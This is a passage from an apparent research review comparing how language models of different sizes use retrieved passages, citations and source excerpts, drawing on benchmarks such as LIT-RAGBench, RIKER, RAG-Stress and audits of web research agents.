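To apply this at scale, Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro label each pair of question and context. Its labels matched human ones in 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases. They also tested a simpler rule, which counts a context as sufficient if it contains the correct answer as a string. That rule was right 81% of the time, and 87% of the contexts that passed it were sufficient. This gives Pandey's method only weak support, because most of the contexts in this test were at least closely related to their questions, whereas searching 500,000 passages for a string creates far more opportunities for coincidental matches.

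The human labels allow the cleanest comparison between models. The table shows what each model did with the 63 sufficient and 52 insufficient contexts.

| Model | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: declined | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
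| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Joren and colleagues conclude that large models do well when the context is sufficient but often give wrong answers when it isn't. Smaller models often fail even with sufficient context. In a research agent, better sources would therefore mainly help large models.

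The contrast is much less clear than that summary suggests. In the table, Gemma was wrong with sufficient context about twice as often as GPT-4o, but it still answered most of the questions correctly. The gap was much wider on two larger sets of questions. With contexts that Gemini labelled sufficient, Gemma got 27.5% right on FreshQA, which asks about recent events, and 23.3% on Musique, which requires combining several facts, while GPT-4o got 89.1% and 83.4%. On HotpotQA the two were close, at 64.1% and 71.9%. Joren and colleagues attribute Gemma's better result there to shorter contexts, since each question came with only five retrieved snippets, compared with up to 6,000 tokens in the other two sets. Gemma may therefore have struggled with the length of the text rather than with using evidence in general.

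Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, is small only by comparison. The paper gives no breakdown by sufficiency for Mistral 7B, its one truly small model. Overall accuracy did not simply rise with size, however. With retrieved text, Mistral got 28.8% right on Musique, while Gemma, with nearly four times as many parameters, got 18.4%. Retrieval raised Mistral's score from 6.6% to 28.8% on Musique and from 32.0% to 46.6% on HotpotQA, whereas Pandey found the opposite effect with searched passages for every model.

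The labels also have problems. Gemini labelled 55.4% of the Musique contexts insufficient, although the dataset supplies supporting text for every question, and GPT-4o answered 61.4% of the questions with those contexts correctly. Joren and colleagues attribute these correct answers mostly to memory, and also to lucky guesses and labelling errors. If many labels are wrong, some of the failures attributed to missing evidence happened with the evidence in the prompt.

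They also measured how context length affects sufficiency. Shortening the contexts from 6,000 to 2,000 tokens modestly lowered the share labelled sufficient, and extending them to 10,000 made almost no difference. They did not compare the models' answers at the different lengths, so these results concern only what the text contains. Even the shortest context length is several times that of the longest excerpt of a single source in Chaganti's experiment.

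### Newer models and the gap between sizes

Some more recent tests remove memory from the comparison by inventing the facts. Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026), in *LIT-RAGBench*, wrote 54 questions about fictional companies, products and people. Each prompt had at least eight documents of about 512 tokens, only a few of which held the evidence. They added 60 questions that a model should decline, nearly all of them made by removing the evidence from the first 54. These are the English results for six of the 15 models:

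| Model | Right, evidence supplied | Declined, evidence supplied | Rightly declined, evidence missing or faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.6% | 22.2% | 83.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.0% | 7.4% | 85.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 61.8% | 22.2% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 80.6% | 11.1% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 9.3% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0% | 37.0% | 96.7% |

The 8B model failed most often even when given the evidence, so part of the difference between model sizes remains. Many of these questions require arithmetic, reading tables or linking documents, and Itai and colleagues report that smaller models often lost track of an intermediate step. The test therefore measures reasoning as well as the use of sources.

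GPT-5 failed on 17% of the questions with evidence and only 7% of those without it, the reverse of what one would expect from Joren and colleagues. One likely reason is that the prompt told every model to say when it lacked the evidence. Nearly all of Claude Sonnet 4's errors with evidence seem to have been refusals, which are a different problem from a small model's wrong answers. Percentages from 54 questions are rough, since a single question moves them by almost two points.

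Mid-sized models still make both kinds of mistake. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and found that they answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions for which the evidence was insufficient, and refused up to 29.7% of those for which it was sufficient.

Sorting evidence into sufficient and insufficient is rather crude for research reports, where a source often supports only part of a claim. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), a newer benchmark by Zhang and Wu grades evidence on five levels, including partial support from which a model can still infer the answer.

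The best comparison across sizes within one family comes from Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*. They gave Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters the same searched passages from a collection of up to 264 million web documents. Even with a twelfth of the collection, retrieval let each model answer 16% to 21% of the Natural Questions items it had missed without text. Pandey's searched passages did so for at most 8%. With the full collection, the exact-match scores were:

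| Qwen3 model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 25.1% | 49.1% |
| 1.7B | 31.3% | 61.2% |
| 4B | 34.9% | 70.8% |
| 8B | 35.8% | 73.3% |
| 14B | 37.7% | 75.3% |

Most of the improvement comes below 4B parameters. These scores include answers from memory, so Ning and colleagues also estimated how well each model uses the passages. They divided the share of missed questions that retrieval fixed by the share of questions for which a retrieved passage contained the answer string. The ratio peaked at about 42% for the 1.7B and 4B models and was lower for the 14B model.

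This does not necessarily mean that the 14B model reads worse. The numerator covers only the questions the model missed, while the denominator appears to cover all questions and so is the same for every model. A larger model misses fewer questions, and those are probably more obscure, so search also finds their answers less often. That would lower its ratio even if it used every passage as well as the smaller models did. The ratio also relies on matching answer strings, although a search had chosen the passages for the question.

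These tests suggest that models below about 2 billion parameters have serious trouble using a supplied passage, and that larger models keep an advantage when the answer takes several steps. For answers stated outright in one passage, the difference between 4B models and much larger ones may be fairly small. The newest small models named in these comparisons, Phi-4-mini and Qwen3, date from 2025, and later ones may do better.

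### When added passages do harm

The studies disagree most about distraction, the loss of right answers when the prompt contains extra text. Pandey suggests that the added text draws attention away from the question, that the models pay too much attention to whatever comes first, or that the instruction to answer from the context overrides what they know. To test the last idea, Pandey changed the instruction for the 3B model on 200 questions with searched passages:

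| Instruction | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Answer from the context | 12.0% |
| Use the context only if it helps | 12.5% |
| No instruction about the context | 9.0% |
| No passages at all | 19.5% |

Allowing the model to ignore the passages hardly helped, so obedience to the prompt is probably not the main cause. But this test used only one model and did not include oracle passages.

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis varied the number of passages for the same 3B model:

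| Passages in the prompt | Right passage included | Right answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 45% | 39% |
| 3 | 98% | 75% | 13% |
| 5 | 98% | 52% | 31% |

Going from three passages to five lowered the score by 23 points, although the right passage was in the prompt just as often. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider distraction by the extra text a plausible explanation, but the result for one passage does not fit. If extra text were the main problem, the model should have done best with the right passage alone. With one passage, though, it declined to answer far more often than missing passages can explain. When the prompt included the right passage, the model answered correctly about 53% of the time with either one passage or five, compared with 77% with three. The model may be erratic about when it declines. A test of one model on 100 questions is too small to show whether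 three passages is generally the best number.

In Setiawan's experiment, replacing two of the five gold slots with misleadingly similar passages lowered accuracy on answered questions only slightly, from 56.9% to 54.9%. The other three slots still repeated the gold text, which probably made it easier to find.

Large models can also react badly to retrieved text, but in a different way. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and only 52% with it. The text helped the model answer some questions correctly, but it also made the model answer more often when it should have declined.

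Distraction also did not stop Chaganti's 4B model from citing more faithfully as its excerpts grew.

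## Experiments that change what the source says

An experimenter can test whether a model took an answer from a passage or already knew it by changing the passage. Suppose the experimenter asks a model when the first iPhone came out and supplies passages that give the date as 2007, then replaces every 2007 with 1967 and asks again. If the model answers 1967, it took the date from the text. If it still answers 2007, it must have used its parametric memory, since that date is no longer in the prompt. This method, called counterfactual substitution, requires facts that the model could have learned in training, so it would not work with the invented bus lane in Arden.

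Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, ran this test on five sizes of Qwen2.5 and on Llama-3.1-8B. Each model answered 800 questions from ASQA, a dataset whose questions need answers of a few sentences, using five retrieved passages per question. If an answer contained a number, typically a year, that also appeared in the passages but not in the question, the researchers changed that number in the passages and asked again. The 7B Qwen model did answer 1967 to the iPhone question. But when the edited passages dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, it still wrote 1037 and cited two of those passages.

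| Model | Claims from memory | 95% interval | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B | 1.2% | 0.6–2.6% | 6 of 498 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 6.5% | 4.5–9.3% | 27 of 417 |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 8.3% | 6.1–11.2% | 38 of 456 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 8.2% | 6.0–11.2% | 35 of 426 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 13.3% | 10.4–16.9% | 56 of 420 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 15.7% | 12.6–19.4% | 70 of 446 |

Most of these claims followed the text at every model size. Among the Qwen models, the share of claims that came from memory rose with size, except between 3B and 7B. Model family mattered about as much as size. Llama's share was almost twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size.

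### What the rates depend on

The rates depend on how far the false date is from the true one:

| Change to the date | Qwen2.5, 7B | Qwen2.5, 14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years (used above) | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

A model that rejects a wildly implausible date shows good judgement, so Abbas and colleagues call what they measure resistance to contradicting evidence. The smallest change to the source probably gives the best estimate of how often memory overrides an ordinary source. Even then, the test shows only what a model does when source and memory disagree. When they agree, the model may have used either or both.

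The first version of the experiment changed dates in the body of each passage but not in the title, so a model could read "2016" in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" and the researchers would count its answer as memory. Human annotators exposed the problem when they disagreed with the automatic labels. Correcting it and excluding questions that contained the date lowered the rate of answers counted as memory from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7B Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

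In a second check, three annotators judged 120 answers from the 14B model. Their majority verdict matched the automatic label 82.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the answer was labeled as coming from the text, but the annotators thought it came from memory. Most of these answers contained both the false date and an objection to it. Asked when *Jersey Shore* ended, for example, the model gave the edited year, 2029, with a warning that the source might contain an error.

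In 140 cases, the 14B model gave the false date, stated the one it remembered and objected to the source. The 7B model did this only once. The table counts all of these answers as claims from the text. Excluding them raises the 14B model's rate of answering from memory from 13.3% to 20.0%. The remembered date appears in 196 of the 14B model's 420 answers (47%), compared with 8% for the 7B model, so the 13.3% rate greatly understates the part memory plays in the bigger model's answers. In a research report, giving the source's date with a warning is also better than silently picking either date.

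The test covers only numbers, and the researchers discarded the 19% to 24% of edited cases in which the second answer did not show where the number came from. On two other question sets, one of which asks for long explanations, so few answers contained a suitable number that the 7B rates are based on four claims from memory in one set and three in the other.

More importantly for source exposure, the method can test only details in the supplied text. A model most needs its memory when a short excerpt leaves a detail out, as Chaganti's 400-character excerpts must often have done. These rates therefore can't show how many of the unsupported claims in that experiment came from memory.

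### Why citations and judges miss it

In models of 3B and above, 89% to 100% of claims from memory had a citation, about the same share as claims from the text. The two kinds of citation look the same, but after the edit, those on claims from memory point to passages that give a different date.

Abbas and colleagues tested how well entailment judges distinguish between claims a model made from memory and claims it took from the text. They used AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen claim from memory as more suspicious than a randomly chosen claim from the text, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their main judge, given the best-matching passage for each claim, scored between 0.45 and 0.55 across the six models. Three other entailment models did little better. When the main judge received only the passage that the 7B model had cited, it scored 0.53.

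The researchers' explanation is that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with its answer. If the source is unaltered and gives the same figure the model remembers, such as 1037, even a perfect judge would accept the claim.

But this cannot explain the result with edited passages, where the cited text no longer agrees with the remembered date. For the 7B model, the cited passage contained the claimed number for 96.5% of the claims from the text and none of the 35 from memory. Searching the passage for the number would therefore have separated the two groups almost perfectly. The entailment judges apparently gave too little weight to the number. The main judge even gave the claims from memory higher support scores on average, 0.33 against 0.21.

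This second failure matters more for measuring faithfulness, because those claims really are unsupported. Chaganti's main judge is also an entailment classifier, so it may have accepted some claims with the wrong number.

The model's own probabilities give a better signal. Comparing its predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages gave an average AUROC of 0.79. But this comparison mostly detects whether the model already knows the number. The 7B model could produce the number without the passages for 220 claims, but it followed the edited text in 191 of them. Among claims whose number a model could produce without the passages, the AUROC fell to 0.65. If an agent used this signal to flag claims made from memory, more than half of its flags would be wrong.

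The name matching that van Dort and Heuss found in Llama-3.1-8B is a possible reason why models cite remembered claims so readily. When the document says "Kampala is the capital of Uganda" and the question asks for Uganda's capital, the process has roughly three stages:

- In the earliest layers, the model links "Uganda" in the document to "Uganda" in the question. Changing the internal values at the second "Uganda" was enough to break or restore the citation, although the wording of the question stayed the same.
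- In layers 10 to 20, many components combine their signals. Disrupting one attention head there could remove over 60% of the tendency to cite, but restoring a single head typically recovered only 10% to 30%.
- Later layers make the bracket that opens a citation more likely than the full stop that would end the sentence.

Strengthening these components by 20% restored over 90% of missing citations, with almost no effect on the answers. Weakening a set of them removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations. Citing and answering therefore seem to be partly separate, although van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces the answer. If the same mechanism operates in longer prompts, a model could cite a passage about the Seljuk Empire because it names the empire, even if the model recalled the date from memory.

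Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated Wallat and colleagues' test of added phrases on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case, they asked it who played the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model answered correctly and cited an article about Heath Ledger. They then added four words from the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

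Such edits moved 9% to 15% of citations on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and 3% on a set based on web pages. The corresponding rate in the original test, which used a much larger model, was 57%, but the two tests chose the added words differently. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents trained from the same Qwen model, and none moved its citations clearly less often.

### Do smaller models depend more on the text?

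The Qwen results suggest that they do. A small model may give the text more weight, or it may have no remembered answer that conflicts with it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, examined both possibilities with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model a false statement, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked about the same fact. Larger models gave the remembered answer more often (rank correlation 0.53).

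Missing knowledge explains part of this. Many of the smaller models could not say who wrote any of the books in the test, so they had no remembered answer to prefer. For kinds of fact that were poorly known, like this one, the correlation with size was about 0.8. It was weaker, at 0.4 to 0.5, for capitals and official languages, which nearly all models above about 1.4B knew.

Other studies find that the trend depends on the models and the kind of text:

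- Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, compared models from two older families. The largest were four times as resistant to false statements as the smallest, but twice as prone to copying arbitrary words from the prompt.
- *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models generally follow the prompt less as they get larger, while Qwen3 models follow it about equally at most sizes.
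- *When Context Misleads* (2026) found the opposite trend in Qwen3 base models, which became less resistant to misleading prompts as they grew. The effect came mainly from worked examples in the prompt.

The wording of a question can matter even more than model size. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, rephrasing the question changed how often Qwen3-14B relied on memory by up to 95 percentage points.

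For a research agent, it matters little whether a small model relies on its sources over what it learned in training or simply has no other information. Either way, the passages it is shown largely determine which facts it reports, and a missing or wrong passage is harder for it to make up for. The Qwen results, however, give no reason to expect this effect to change between 3B and 7B.

### Why Pandey found the opposite

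These results seem to contradict Pandey, who concluded that Qwen2.5 models with 1.5B to 7B parameters mostly ignore the passages they are given. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies count different answers.

Abbas and colleagues start with answers that already share a number with the passages. If a model refuses to answer or writes something unrelated, there is usually nothing to edit, so the question drops out. Pandey counts such answers as failures, and they make up 80% to 85% of the Qwen models' errors. A model could therefore ignore the passages on most questions and still have a low rate of claims from memory. Suppose a model used the passages for 19 of 100 questions, used memory for one, and wrote something irrelevant for the other 80. Pandey would count 80 failures, while Abbas and colleagues would report that 5% of the model's claims came from memory.

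But selection cannot explain the whole gap. The 7B model gave the false number on 391 of all 800 questions, or 49%. The share was also 49% for the 1.5B model, 52% for the 3B model and 62% for the 0.5B model. These models clearly drew on the passages about half the time or more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they mostly ignore what they are given.

The passages probably explain much of the remaining difference. Abbas and colleagues used passages that a search had matched to the question, while many of Pandey's may have contained the answer only by coincidence. Abbas and colleagues also ran the models at 16 bits instead of 4 and included two worked examples in the prompt.

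The tasks also differ in difficulty, since copying a number into an answer of several sentences is easier than giving exactly the right short answer. A copied number also counts as use of the text even if it does not answer the question. This may be why the smallest model has the highest share. Together, the two studies suggest that small models readily copy from relevant text but are less reliable at choosing the right detail.

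### Misleading passages in fifteen systems

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how often false passages make models abandon a correct answer. They first asked each question without any documents and kept the ones the model answered correctly. They then edited one statement in a passage to support a specific wrong answer. Under a "strict" instruction, the model had to rely on the documents even if they seemed mistaken, while a "soft" one allowed it to prefer well-known facts.

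In one example, a model correctly answered "Tomb Raider" without documents. When given a passage edited to support "Uncharted", it kept its answer under the soft instruction but switched to "Uncharted" under the strict instruction.

The table shows how often models adopted the false answer, averaged over the three positions in the passage where the researchers placed it.

| Systems | TriviaQA: soft | TriviaQA: strict | HotpotQA: soft | HotpotQA: strict | SearchQA: soft | SearchQA: strict |
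|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 models used through an online service | 9.8% | 21.9% | 12.2% | 25.5% | 8.5% | 18.8% |
| 4 open models, 7B to 9B | 24.5% | 37.0% | 25.3% | 42.7% | 22.6% | 35.4% |
| 4 trained search agents | 37.6% | 48.0% | 40.0% | 49.9% | 35.5% | 45.5% |

The first group includes GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. Its lower rates fit the idea that larger models rely more on memory, but the groups also differ in training, and each system was scored on the questions it could already answer.

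The rates depend heavily on the setup. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues made sure that the other passages contained neither the right answer nor the false one. Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, running at 4 bits, then adopted the false answer 50% to 54% of the time under the soft instruction and about 64% of the time under the strict one, well above their rates in the main test. The strict instruction also brought no measurable gain in this test on questions the models had originally got wrong, even when the passages were accurate.

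The strict instruction could, however, improve faithfulness, since a claim that repeats its source's error still counts as supported. The study collected short answers without citations, so it did not test this trade-off.

The search agents' high rates may come from training that makes them rely too much on documents, or from other differences between the models. The study cannot separate these explanations because it did not compare the agents with the models they were trained from. It also switched off live search, and Abbas and colleagues did not test agents at all. A working agent could look for a second source when a date seems wrong, or it could copy the wrong date into its notes and use it at every later step.

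## Comparisons of many models given the same search tools or the same sources

Most of the experiments so far vary the text and test a handful of models on it. Testing many models on one task shows how much the choice of model matters. Some studies give every model the same sources, so differences in the scores should come from the models. Others compare complete agents that each do their own searching. An agent may score badly in these comparisons because it wrote carelessly, found worse sources, or attempted harder claims.

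### Ten generators on one search system

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility near Chicago, has decades of logbooks, technical reports, repair requests and chat messages. Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues (2026), in *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation*, describe an assistant that searches these records and answers staff questions with citations. They ran 50 questions through it with ten generators and kept the search components and the judge the same.

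They measured recall, the share of the reference answer's essential facts that the generator's answer includes, and hallucination, the share of the generator's claims that the retrieved records do not support. Hallucination is not exactly the reverse of faithfulness, because a claim counts as supported if any retrieved record supports it, even one the answer doesn't cite. In one case the assistant gave the right mirror settings but cited a neighbouring logbook entry, and its hallucination rate for that answer was zero.

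Recall varied fairly little across the models, from 58.1% to 70.3%, while hallucination rates ranged from 5.6% to 30.6%. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion parameters, had the lowest hallucination rate. The rate was 8.7% for GPT-5.4, which the facility normally uses, and 30.1% to 30.6% for the open models with 400 to 675 billion parameters. Sainju and colleagues conclude that recall depends on retrieval, while faithfulness depends on the generator and is unrelated to parameter count.

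The point about size is based on few models, because the paper gives parameter counts only for the open ones. The smallest it names is Gemma, so the study provides no evidence about models small enough to run on a laptop. Training is more likely than size to explain the differences. Across three generations of OpenAI models, the hallucination rate fell from 22.8% to 10.3% and then 8.7%.

The recall scores may favour OpenAI's models, because GPT-5.4 wrote the questions and models from the same family helped produce the reference answers. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall overall, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B had the highest among the open models.

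One of the paper's tests also shows that faithfulness depends on more than the generator. On 19 of the questions, Sainju and colleagues replaced the component that re-ranks search results with an older method that usually failed. Recall fell from 64.5% to 31.8%, and hallucination rose from 7.7% to 30.0%, with the same generator writing the answers. In this small sample, bad retrieval made one of the more faithful generators hallucinate about as much as the worst of the ten.

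Hallucination was also higher on medium questions, where the evidence was often scattered, than on easy ones, averaging 21.6% and 3.4% respectively. Sainju and colleagues found that when the search returned only part of the evidence, the generator filled the gaps with poorly supported details. A generator may do much the same with an excerpt that stops too soon.

Small differences between the generators mean little. When the researchers compared versions of the search system, the 95% intervals for differences in hallucination typically extended six to eight points either way. Gemma's lead over GPT-5.4 could easily be due to chance, but its lead over the largest open models is much harder to explain that way. The paper reports an overall hallucination rate of 8.7%, but its rates for easy, medium and hard questions combine to 13.7%, perhaps because one calculation weights every question equally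 and the other weights every claim equally.

The ten generators may not have received the same evidence, either. The assistant scores each draft and can search up to two more times if the draft is weak. A separate model can also trigger a rewrite. Weaker generators may therefore have received different records or more help, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

### Why a generator effect leaves room for an exposure effect

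If faithfulness depends on the generator, it may seem odd that Chaganti could raise it just by lengthening the excerpts. But the facility study changed the model and kept the text nearly constant, while Chaganti changed the text and kept the model constant. An invented example shows how both can matter:

| | Short excerpts | Long excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Generator B | 0.70 | 0.85 |

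A study that uses only long excerpts finds that model B beats model A by 0.25, and another that tests only model A finds that longer excerpts raise its score by 0.20. Both findings are correct, but neither can show that B gains less than A from the extra text. Showing that requires a study that tests several models, each at several excerpt lengths.

### All the documents in one prompt

Roig compared models given the same sources using a benchmark called RIKER, which puts every document in the prompt so that models don't need to search. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (Roig, 2025), a program generates a database of made-up facts and then turns it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. Because the database contains every answer, the program can score the models without a judge. A follow-up by Roig (2026), *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document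 Q&A Scenarios?*, covers 35 open models with 1 to 480 billion parameters.

Some questions ask for a fact in one document, such as the monthly rent in a lease. Others require combining documents, for instance to count one landlord's leases. The rest ask about people or details that do not appear, such as the pet deposit in a lease that has no pet clause, and the right response is to say so. These are results from the follow-up, with about 32,000 tokens of documents in the prompt:

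| Model | Finds a stated fact | Combines documents | Invents a missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 14B | 82.9% | 65.4% | 25.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | 88.3% | 75.5% | 22.1% |
| Qwen 2.5, 72B | 94.4% | 81.1% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 67.0% | 34.2% | 40.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 90.0% | 72.6% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 95.1% | 85.7% | 26.5% |
| Qwen3, 4B, original | 80.2% | 42.5% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3, 4B, July 2025 version | 88.2% | 75.6% | 25.9% |
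| Qwen3, 235B | 96.2% | 94.9% | 20.2% |
| GLM 4.5 | 97.7% | 96.3% | 1.9% |

Within the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, larger models were better at finding and combining facts, but size had much less effect on how often they invented facts. Qwen 2.5 improved on this by only four points from 14B to 72B, and the 70B Llama invented facts more often than the 8B. GLM 4.5, a large model from another company, almost never invented anything. Roig concludes that a model's ability to avoid inventing facts comes mostly from training.

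The newer of the two 4B models invented facts less than half as often as the original and came within six points of the 235B model. Part of the improvement may come from its longer context window, because 32,000 tokens of documents nearly fill the original's standard window.

The newer version is also the model Chaganti used. It found 88% of the stated facts among 32,000 tokens, about four times the size of Chaganti's whole context window. Trouble finding plainly stated facts therefore probably explains little of the 42% of claims that Chaganti's judge rejected even with the longest excerpts. The comparison is loose because a RIKER question points to a particular fact, while a report writer has to choose what to say and reword it.

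The 26% rate of invention may be more relevant to those claims. A generator given an excerpt that leaves out a result is in a similar position to a model asked about pets when the lease has no pet clause. But the generator can leave the result out of its report, whereas a model tested on RIKER is asked directly for the missing detail.

### Small models lose more as the text grows

Roig's first study shows how well two Qwen3 models found stated facts as the documents grew:

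| Length of documents | Qwen3, 4B (July 2025) | Qwen3, 235B |
|---|---|---|
| 32K tokens | 86.6% | 85.2% |
| 128K tokens | 75.0% | 92.3% |
| 200K tokens | 54.3% | 83.5% |

The two models were level at 32K, but the 4B model was 29 points behind at 200K. The questions differ between lengths, which may be why the larger model did better at 128K than at 32K. In the follow-up, the gap in overall accuracy was 11 points at 32K, 20 at 128K and 18 at 200K. Both studies suggest that very long prompts hurt a small model's performance more than a larger model's. They do not show whether this is also true between 8K and 32K, the range that matters most on a laptop.

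Some of the 4B model's failures have little to do with reading. At 200K, it hit the output limit on 37% of the questions that required combining documents, usually because it had started repeating itself. The 235B model hit the limit on 3.5% of them. A research agent with this problem would produce a broken report, and its faithfulness score might not show why.

Text length generally affected the rate of invention less than the choice of model did. Among the 26 models that Roig tested at both 32K and 128K, the median increase in that rate was about four percentage points, and it fell for seven models when the text was longer. At 32K alone, rates ranged from about 1% to 78% across models. Length mattered much more for some models, such as GLM 4.6, whose rate rose from 7% at 32K to about 70% at 200K.

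Small differences in how often models invented answers in the first study are unreliable. Its percentages imply that it had only 11 questions about missing facts at 32K, compared with 126 in the follow-up. Qwen3-Next-80B invented answers to 41% of these questions in the first study and 7% in the follow-up.

### Fourteen agents on the open web

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models as complete research agents that each searched the web and wrote cited reports. The researchers then opened every cited page and checked whether the link worked, whether the page was on topic, and whether it supported the claim.

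For each of the twelve models, at least 94% of links worked, but the cited pages supported between 24% and 77% of the claims, depending on the model. A working link to a page on the right topic is therefore weak evidence that the page supports the claim.

Smaller models from the same vendor did not always do worse:

| Vendor | Smaller model | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5: 68.9% | Opus 4.5: 76.8%; Opus 4.6: 54.2% |
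| OpenAI | GPT-5 Mini: 38.9% | GPT-5.2: 58.8%; GPT-5.4: 47.7% |
| Google | Gemini 3 Flash: 45.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 48.5% |

Haiku beat Opus 4.6 by 15 points but trailed Opus 4.5 by 8. It also beat the mid-sized Sonnet 4.5, which scored 51.8%. GPT-5 Mini trailed GPT-5.4 by 9 points, while GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2 differed by 11. A model's version often mattered more than its size. These vendors do not publish parameter counts, so "smaller" here refers only to a model's place in the product range.

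The scores also depend on how each model formats its citations. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the software applies it to every uncited sentence before it, so a single page linked after a paragraph must support the whole paragraph, including the model's own comments. The software also checks each source separately, so a sentence that correctly combines information from two pages can fail twice.

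It is unclear how much of each page the judge received. Onweller and colleagues cut pages to 5,000 characters for the topic check. They mention no cut for the support check, but their published procedure passes the same stored page to both. If the cut applied there too, the judge would have rejected correct claims whose evidence appeared further down the page, since it counted missing or uncertain evidence as a failure. The paper reports a manual review of 50 to 100 verdicts but not how often the reviewers agreed with the judge.

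The samples also seem to be small. The paper describes 130 questions, but each model was probably given only 30, because the share of questions that yielded a cited report is a multiple of one thirtieth for every model. Pixtral Large produced a cited report for 17% of its questions, so its 51.4% support would come from five reports.

### More searching and less support

Onweller and colleagues also limited two models to between 2 and 150 tool calls, the steps in which an agent searches or opens a page. This is how often the cited pages supported the claims:

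| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

The paper describes this as an average drop of about 42%, but it is a drop of about 42 percentage points, the mean of 62 and 22. The models lost 79% and 28% of their initial support, or 53% on average.

The paper does not say how many claims lie behind each figure, but the percentages are consistent with very small totals. GPT-5.4's 78.6% matches 11 supported claims out of 14. Claude's scores from 10 to 100 calls all fit totals between 39 and 49 claims, although multiples of those totals would fit too. If the totals were that small, Claude's decline after 10 calls could be chance. GPT-5.4's fall from 46% to 17% is probably too steep to be chance, but claims from the same report tend to fail together, which makes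 this less certain.

Onweller and colleagues blame information overload. That is plausible, but a longer search changes several things at once. An agent that makes two tool calls can make only a few claims, mostly about pages it has just opened. An agent that makes 150 may attempt more obscure claims, and may have discarded or shortened the early pages by the time it writes. If so, the problem would be source exposure, because the agent would have more sources but see less of each.

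The result therefore does not contradict Chaganti, who lengthened the excerpts without asking the agent to search more. A log of GPT-5.4's prompt as it wrote each claim would show whether the prompt still contained the supporting passage.

Across different models, more searching went with more support, although it went with less support within each of the two models tested. The commercial models made 73 to 211 tool calls while the open models made 7 to 60, and two of the three open models had the lowest support of all. The commercial models are probably better generators, which would hide any harm from the extra searching.

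### The same company with a different search mode

An earlier audit, *DeepTRACE*, shows how much the system around a model can matter. Venkit, Laban and colleagues put 303 questions to public search and research services in 2025. Their "citation accuracy", the share of citations whose source supports the statement, is close to faithfulness. They also counted the relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported.

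| Service | Search mode: citation accuracy | Search mode: unsupported statements | Research mode: citation accuracy | Research mode: unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 31.4% | 58.9% | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| You.com | 68.3% | 30.8% | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Perplexity | 49.0% | 31.6% | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 65.8% | 23.1% | 62.1% | 90.2% |

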